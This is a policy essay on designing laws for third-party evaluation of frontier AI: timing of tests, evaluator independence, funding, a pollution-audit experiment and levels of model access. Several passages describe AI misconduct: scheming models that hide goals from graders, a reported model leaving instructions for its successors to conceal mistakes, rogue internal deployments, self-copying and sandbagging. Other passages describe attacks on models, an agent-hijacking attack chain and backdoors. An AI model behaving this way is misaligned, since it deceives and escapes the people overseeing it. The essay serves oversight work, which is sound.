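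A law can also require periodic assessments of the company that aren't triggered by any particular model. METR piloted this kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. It concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment "much more promising" for risks from misaligned models than assessing one model at its public release.

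Periodic assessments also go out of date. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months and planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, between the first assessment and the planned repeat. A rule that requires periodic assessments therefore also needs to require them after certain events, such as when a new internal model clearly outperforms the last one.

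### Why testing the finished model may be too late

Manufacturers test cars and toys before sale because the main danger is to the customer. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI can endanger the public before it has any customers. Thieves could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it. An agent working inside the company could, even during training, pursue a goal that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

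METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risks from internal use by stopping that use, but once the model exists, someone can steal it even if nobody is running it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still thinks a test before release is probably necessary.

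Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

Testing before internal use won't catch everything either. OpenAI describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. An outsider using similar tests a month earlier would probably have missed the behaviour too. This is a good reason to keep the first internal use small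 and closely monitored, and to test again before giving the whole company access.

A late test also leaves no time to act on the result. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides on release. If the evaluator reports two days before a launch, the developer has to postpone the launch or skip the fixing and retesting.

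### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a different argument for evaluating models earlier, based on the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it judges well when to misbehave, so that it does nothing obviously wrong while people can see it, and if its reasoning is also too obscure for people to work out how it would act in other situations.

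A model might not have both properties throughout training. Halfway through, it might still write out in plain words that it is pleasing its graders in order to keep its own goals. Further training could remove the words and leave the goals. Someone who tests only the final checkpoint would then find nothing, while someone who tests the earlier one might. Apollo proposes three kinds of training-run assessment:

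- **Checkpoint evaluations** test checkpoints from several points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests, or the evaluator can query the checkpoints itself. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can follow up on odd results.
- **Data inspections** examine the example answers, practice tasks and reward signals that shaped the model, and its recorded attempts at the tasks. These can show whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour.
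- **Process reviews** examine the developer's record of what went wrong during training and what it changed in response.

Suppose a developer notices alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains it on some better-looking examples. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer may have taught the model to stop writing such things down. Evaluators can't tell from the final checkpoint how many rounds there were, but they could find out by reviewing the training process.

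Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge outside an experiment, and that it doesn't know how to test for one correctly even with perfect access. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a second-hand Russian news report, describes a possible real case of concealment. According to the report, OpenAI found during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model was leaving instructions for its later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. If accurate, this shows that concealment can appear during training, but not that it would have been undetectable in the finished model.

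### Cost, delay, leaks and too many checkpoints

The main practical objection to outside testing before release is that it delays the launch, because the evaluator needs a final or nearly final model. Apollo expects training-run assessments to avoid this delay because they happen alongside training. It also suggests keeping early assessments separate from the release schedule while evaluators learn how to do them. Developers would find that easier to accept, but a finding that arrives after release can't affect the decision to release.

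Early assessments still take staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that developers need people to set up secure access and oversee the evaluators, and those with the right experience may already be busy. Apollo doubts that developers would make up this time through free debugging, because they already look hard for the faults that hurt their products and know their own systems better than any outside evaluator.

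Leaks are a more serious worry when evaluators examine a model during training than at release. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence or two, such as details of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. An evaluator who learns a short secret can't unlearn it, so the developer has to rely mainly on a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

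Another decision is which checkpoint to evaluate. A training run can produce many, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation just before release. Testing only an early version repeats the problem with GPT-4 in 2023. But developers can supply more than one version. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

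A statute could use events to define which versions are evaluated: the first checkpoint that clearly beats the developer's previous best model, the version that staff are about to use widely, and the version the developer intends to release. It could also let the evaluator pick extra checkpoints from a complete list, so that the developer can't choose only flattering ones. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with METR partly does this. METR can sample "relevant checkpoints" from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article by thezvi that quotes the agreement's terms.

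"Release" also needs a definition. OpenAI ran a preview of GPT-5.6 before making it generally available. If a law requires a test "before deployment" but doesn't say whether a preview counts as deployment, a developer could give the model to selected customers before bringing in the evaluator.

### How long evaluators get

The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators have often had much less. These 20 business days are separate from the 20-day public call that a developer may use to search for evaluators.

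| Time | Examples | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Under a week | SecureBio on Astra; Apollo Research and UK AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Existing tests, public benchmarks and basic prompting |
| One to three weeks | Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, who had one week | Finding obvious weaknesses and a rough level of ability, with little time to build new tests or rerun failed ones |
| 20 business days | The EU Code's minimum for most evaluations | Adapting and debugging tests, writing some for this model, and repeating runs to get firmer statistics |
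| Six weeks to four months | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI, under the November 2026 agreements | Studying a developer's own tests and, in Apollo's case, its training data and internal use |

The law should require adequate staffing as well as a minimum evaluation window, because one part-time evaluator could satisfy a 20-day rule. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so that a longer window means more expert hours, but a drafter can't assume this. Even the longest window before release may be too short for some studies, such as a biology trial whose results came months after the testing.

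Short evaluation windows make unexpected capabilities especially hard to find. An evaluator with four days will mostly run existing tests, but an unexpected capability may first appear as an odd result that someone needs time to investigate.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how much this follow-up can matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI had early access to the product and later tested the released version. CAISI's experts found two security flaws and at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

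### One model's calendar

In a hypothetical schedule, a developer trains a model over 11 weeks of reinforcement learning. Staff across the company start using it in week 14. The developer settles on a release version at the start of week 20, releases it in week 26, and lets it operate a web browser in week 38. The six weeks of internal use before the release version match the minimum for Mythos Preview, and the test of the release version lasts 20 business days, as in the EU Code.

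| When outsiders test | What they test | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 7 | A checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning | A faulty task that rewards the model for hiding failed work, while the model still writes about doing so | Abilities that appear later in training |
| Weeks 12–13 | The version staff are about to use | Hacking ability that would let the model escape a test environment | Behaviour that appears only in long, real tasks |
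| Weeks 20–23 | The release version and its safeguards | Prompts that get past the safeguards; abilities gained since week 13 | Concealment that later training has hidden |
| Week 38 | The released model with its new browser | Web pages that hijack the model | Harm in the first 12 weeks after release |

If the law requires only the test in weeks 20–23, staff will have used the model, with any dangerous hacking ability it has, for six weeks before outsiders first see it. Fixing the faulty training task will also be much more expensive, because the developer might have to return to an early checkpoint and redo most of the training since, just before a launch. In week 7, it could have corrected the task and repeated a few days of training.

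The tests also differ in how much they slow the developer. Training can continue during the week 7 test. The test in weeks 12–13 delays wide internal use by two weeks, although a small, monitored group could start earlier. The test of the release version takes four weeks, followed by two more for fixes and retesting.

While evaluators are scarce, a first statute could reasonably require tests before wide internal use and before release, and again after a major change such as giving the model a browser. It could leave assessments of training runs to pilot programs for now, since the people proposing them are still working out how to do them.

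## Deciding who may evaluate, who assigns them and who pays

A law that requires outside evaluation has to settle who is qualified to evaluate, who picks the evaluator for each job, and who pays. Illinois and California have rules on auditors' competence and financial ties, but both let the company choose and pay its own auditor. The best experiment on auditors, a study of pollution audits in India, suggests that rules on qualifications achieve little under that arrangement.

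### Who is qualified

Evaluators can declare that they follow a standard, the state can keep a public register of them, or the state can license them and withdraw the licence for bad work.

Evaluators declare their own compliance with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, by filling in a checklist. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it complies. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove an unfavourable result. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs and discloses that funding, but it refuses any payment that depends on the findings.

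Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps on conflicts of interest. The standard is about 19 pages long, against roughly one page for the policy that medical journal editors use, and he finds no sign that its writers drew on the research about conflicts in other fields. He objects to four gaps in particular:

- The checklist has a question about staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.
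- The developer may not control the evaluator, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from doing so. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's shareholding. Two American heart associations are stricter about the experts who write their guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.
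- No specific question would reveal that an evaluator had given his shares in the developer to his sister.
- An evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without anyone disclosing them.

AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would report some of these anyway. METR seems to have done this in November 2026, when one of the people assessing Anthropic was in talks about a job there. METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, but Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures.

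A statute could require evaluators to disclose these ties, including job negotiations, past consulting and close relatives. Disclosing four years of past work would burden evaluators very little, while banning them for four years would exclude many of the few people who can do the job.

The Forum set stricter conditions for embedded evaluators in a public letter on 18 September 2026, which more than 100 people signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

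1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and mitigate their conflicts. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. This covers every frontier developer, so it excludes an evaluator that a competitor owns, which AEF-1 does not.
2. Each developer takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
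3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak to the developer's board without a filter, and the developer can redact their reports only for a limited time and for listed reasons. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to describe their methods and results.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
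5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees who do comparable work. AEF-1 is less demanding, since SecureBio's version of it is to request the access it needs and report when it didn't get enough.

Some signatories run evaluation organisations, including Transluce and Vals AI, so they have an interest in how people define independence. The letter doesn't define "significant" business, so a drafter who copied the phrase would need to add a figure, such as a share of the evaluator's revenue.

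A public register, such as the one California is creating, lets the state see who is working as an auditor and gives people somewhere to send complaints. But being listed isn't evidence that an auditor can find a dangerous capability.

A licence can require evaluators to prove their competence before they start work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests criteria that would suit a licence: a record of successful red teaming, strong internal security and a list of approved methods that can change as the technology does. It would make sense to license evaluators by speciality, because an organisation excellent at biology may know nothing about hacking. In Europe, the Code of Practice calls for "qualified" evaluators, and the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence they should have (European Commission, *Requirements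 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

The threat of losing a licence only works if the regulator can discover bad work and can manage without the evaluator. If only two organisations in a country can test for biological risks, suspending one could delay evaluations that the law requires, so the regulator might tolerate a lot of bad work.

### The conflicts that people in the field report

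Evaluators need developers to invite them back. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have told her they must be careful for this reason, and she wonders what they avoid saying. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because an evaluator still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

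METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. Free computing is valuable to an evaluator because long tests of AI agents use a lot of it. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

SecureBio controls its own write-up and publishes its own report alongside the developer's, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a finding. But an evaluator worried about losing access next year could still choose an easier test, and a reader of the report would have trouble noticing.

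#### Staff who move, and their families

People regularly move between developers and evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. She also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished.

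Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating frontier models. This is a good argument for letting former employees evaluate, but a much weaker one for letting them evaluate a company whose shares they still own. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to stay out of Apollo's evaluations of it. A statute could require the same of every evaluator.

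#### Accenture and Anthropic

The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the evaluation partnership on the day the Forum published its letter. On the public record, the partnership compares with the letter's conditions as follows:

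| Condition | What is public | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's products | No, because of the other business |
| Several evaluators | The deal is non-exclusive, and METR also had staff inside Anthropic by mid-October | Partly |
| Openness | Anthropic's announcement notes that there are no standards yet for how embedded evaluators report | Unsettled |
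| Secure funding and no retaliation | Each company "expects" to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Not shown |
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's" | Depends on which employee |

The letter gives no figure, so whether the two companies' other business is "significant" is open to argument. But Accenture stands to gain when more businesses adopt Anthropic's models, and a worrying evaluation could slow adoption. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't address it.

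Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make it less dependent on Anthropic. But if Accenture invests $1 billion in evaluation, it will want developers to keep hiring it, and a reputation for harsh reports might deter them.

Anthropic defends paying Accenture directly by saying the work is urgent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that METR would fund its own part of the embedded evaluation.

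#### Shared funders and a shared worldview

Critics also say the nonprofits are too similar to each other. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires and their foundations tie the Forum's members to the AI industry. Other critics object to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about an AI catastrophe. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

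These complaints imply different mistakes. An evaluator that wants to please a developer might understate a risk, while one that expects AI to cause a catastrophe might overstate it. METR's statement about its funding addresses the complaint that developers pay it, but not the complaint that its staff share a worldview, which would be hard to rebut with any statement.

Using evaluators from different backgrounds would help more. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives are looking beyond the existing safety groups, and that contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients. Contractors are less likely to share the nonprofits' worldview, but they depend on clients for business. A developer could bring in one nonprofit and one contractor and let them publish their disagreements, as the Forum's letter recommends.

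### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The experiment tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and air emissions, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

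The formal rules for the auditors were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

In practice, everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost most auditors to take and analyse the samples. Some auditors apparently hadn't taken complete readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

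#### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
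- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same places in the factory. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings to put all the pollutants on the same scale. They averaged the scores for six water pollutants and for three air pollutants, then averaged those two figures to get the auditor's score. A score of 0 meant the auditor matched the back-checks, and a score of 1 meant the auditor's readings were one standard deviation too high. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit,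 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to factories in the old system. These visits did not affect anyone's pay. They let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

#### What happened

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, because these were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

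Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. They reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared the same firm's work in each. This suggests the incentives changed how auditors behaved, and that the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

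About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the new group was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so these factories risked the most if auditors reported honestly.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Back-checks alone give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because an auditor who wants factories to hire it again still benefits from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor who is paid more but never checked could take the higher fee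 and a bribe as well.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI evaluators face the same incentive that the experiment weakened, because developers choose most of them, pay some of them and decide whether to invite them back. Gujarat is also a warning for any legislature that plans to rely on a register or a licence, since it shows that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough if nobody checks the auditors' work.

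The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap audits that were only a formality, whereas AI evaluators have published findings that embarrass developers. Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators make false statements in a developer's favour. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

The other big difference is that it's easier to measure pollution again. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. In AI, this works for only part of the job:

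| What the evaluator reports | Can a second team check it? |
|---|---|
| The developer completed a safety review on a certain date | Yes, from the records |
| A saved checkpoint scored 62% on a fixed test | Mostly, by repeating the test with the same harness and settings |
| The model can't help a novice make a weapon | Partly, because a better tester might get more out of the model |
| The model has no dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for | No, since a second team could miss the same thing |

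A state institute could therefore copy the back-checks for the first two kinds of claim. It could require developers to keep every checkpoint an evaluator tests and then repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. If its results differed from the evaluator's, it would look for an innocent explanation before blaming the evaluator, because AI models can give different answers to the same question.

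For the harder claims, the state could test evaluators on a case where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues describe a contract, proposed in economics by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With AI, the state could train a hidden dangerous skill or habit into a copy of a model and give it to an evaluator alongside an ordinary copy. An evaluator that repeatedly missed what was planted would deserve less trust when it reported that a real model was safe. But finding a planted skill wouldn't prove that the evaluator could find one that arose naturally, which might look quite different.

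AI also has far fewer evaluators and companies to evaluate. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of factories, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and work out who was accurate. In a country with six frontier developers and two biology evaluators, random assignment would only choose between those two, and collecting enough back-checks to rank them would take years.

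### Credit ratings and platform audits

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could have the same problem.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that bond issuers paid and one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.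 The agency evidently had people who could do the work well, so testing its competence wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Reformers mostly did not change who chooses the rater or auditor. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that oversees the auditors of public companies and can decide who may audit, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

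The European Union more recently chose the same basic arrangement for the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires them to hire and pay an independent auditor to audit them at least once a year. The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audited matters from a year before the audit until a year after.

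The restriction on other services is a useful model for AI, where Accenture has two roles at Anthropic with no such gap between them. An AI version should be broader, though, because the European wording would let Accenture argue that promoting Claude to businesses isn't "related" to evaluating its safety. The ten-year limit looks lenient, given that a three-year limit didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

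An independent auditor is also of little use if the law defines the audit too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Who should pay

Apollo Research asks developers to pay it a fair market rate. It argues that evaluation should grow into a normal, established industry, and that evaluators deserve fair compensation until a better system exists. To limit the conflict of interest, it refuses payment that depends on the result and doesn't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator paid a flat fee can still lose next year's contract if the developer dislikes its findings.

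Evaluators funded by philanthropy do not need a contract with the developer, but they depend on their donors. If a donor owns shares in a developer, the evaluator again has a conflict of interest, and the public is less likely to see it. A statute could require evaluators to disclose their large donors and any significant stakes those donors hold in frontier developers. Donors can also stop giving at any time, so it would be unwise for a permanent legal duty to rely on gifts.

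With a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and somebody else pays the evaluators from it. The payments could be voluntary, or the law could impose a levy. Tech Policy Press points out that competitors who pool money can run into antitrust trouble, and suggests independent management to reduce that risk. The AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran, is a precedent.

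Even when evaluators are paid from a pool, someone still has to choose them. If the developer keeps that right, it can respond to a harsh report by picking someone else the next year, and the first evaluator loses the work. Anthropic's support for pooled or government funding therefore covers only half of what the researchers did in Gujarat.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing their auditors and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has reason to want an accurate evaluation. Insurance should work best for harms common enough to price. An insurer has no past claims to help it price the risk from an ability that no model has had before, and the worst accidents could cost more than the insurer owns.

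### Who should assign the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines pooled payment with outside assignment. The proposal has four steps:

1. The federal government creates a clearinghouse and directly oversees the firms that audit AI.
2. Auditors go through a formal accreditation process with minimum standards.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market.
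4. When a company needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns one of the accredited auditors, so the company can't shop around.

This is close to the Gujarat system and goes further than the Sarbanes-Oxley model, in which companies still pick their own auditors. The main thing missing from the outline is back-checks. Without them, the clearinghouse might not know whether the auditor had done good work, even though the developer hadn't chosen the auditor.

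The opt-in fee is also a weakness. A developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, and each developer that stays out leaves less money for the rest. A legislature could fix this by making the fee compulsory for every developer the law covers, perhaps setting it in proportion to revenue or training compute.

The Federation prefers a clearinghouse to testing by a federal agency partly because it expects two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to weaken agencies' expertise and their independence from party politics. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could also face political pressure. Some officials already distrust particular evaluators and might press the clearinghouse to exclude them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned more generally that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The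 Straits Times. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's leaders and published reasons for refusing accreditation would make such pressure harder to apply.

Assigning evaluators also has a practical drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A developer may be even less forthcoming with an evaluator it didn't choose, so the law would have to give the assigned evaluator a right to access.

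The options combine payment and choice in different ways:

| Who pays | Who chooses | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Accenture at Anthropic; EU platform audits | The evaluator wants to keep the client |
| Donors | Developer decides whom to let in | METR | The evaluator wants to keep its access and its donors |
| Pooled fund | Developer | A fund without assignment | The evaluator can still lose future work |
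| Pooled fund | Clearinghouse | The Federation's proposal | Developers can opt out, and officials may interfere |
| Government | Government | Testing by a state institute | Depends on the budget and on politics |

While there are few evaluators, a first statute could let each developer pick one and have a public body assign a second from an approved list, at random where more than one has the right skills. A compulsory levy would fund both at a fixed rate that covers the real cost of the work. Both evaluators would test the same checkpoints and publish separately. If the evaluators chosen by developers kept finding fewer problems than the assigned ones, the legislature would have a good reason to end developers' right to choose.

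## Giving evaluators access to models, records and staff

Even a good evaluator, assigned by a public body at a fair fee, may learn little if the developer provides only a chat window. A drafter therefore has to decide what access the developer must provide. Deeper access produces better evidence, but it also creates more ways to steal the model and gives the evaluator more secrets to protect.

### What each kind of access is for

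| Access | Question it helps answer | What it exposes to theft or leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do? | Almost nothing that customers don't already have |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A model that will help with an attack, and its dangerous answers |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail a task, refuse it or hold back? | Reasoning that the developer hides from customers and rivals |
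| Fine-tuning and token probabilities | What could someone get out of the model with extra training? | Ways around the safeguards, and clues to the model's design |
| Internal workings | Does the model have abilities that its answers don't reveal? | Enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Training records | Did training reward the bad behaviour? | Data and methods that competitors could copy |
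| Staff interviews | What do the records mean, and does the company work the way its documents describe? | Unreleased plans, and secrets short enough to remember |

An evaluator who uses the public interface meets the same filters and usage limits as a customer. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked this time, but not whether the model could give correct instructions without it. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits can prevent an evaluator from running enough tests for reliable statistics.

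To find out what the model can do, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator also needs a way to switch off the separate programs that screen questions and answers. Anyone who stole the evaluator's login would then have a model that wouldn't refuse to help with a cyberattack.

Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. They can help an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming.

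Evaluators have to guess much less when they can see a model's token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picking one. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can only read the model's replies has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer in 50 attempts, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator would see the 2% on the first attempt. But these probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and architecture.

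Fine-tuning a model lets evaluators see what a determined person could get it to do. This is especially important when customers will be able to fine-tune it, or when the developer plans to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

An evaluator with access to a model's internal workings can see and change its calculations as it runs. For example, the evaluator can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the calculations to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Researchers have used these methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find harmful behaviour that questioning the models had not revealed. A dishonest evaluator might use this access to reconstruct parts of the model or, in the worst case, its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the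 company's servers.

Training records and interviews help explain where a behaviour came from. METR also wants incident investigators to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To answer such questions, investigators often need someone to explain the documents. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

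One kind of access usually can't replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator who can interact with a model only by asking it questions would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers), even with access to the full training dataset.

### Three levels of access

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

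| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers with several checkpoints and a helpful-only version; reasoning traces; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; token probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Internal workings; fine-tuning with an objective the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools; broad outline of the training data; the developer's statements about its own results; how well the safeguards perform | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests; settings for tools and data access | Detailed contents of datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on which employees can use what |
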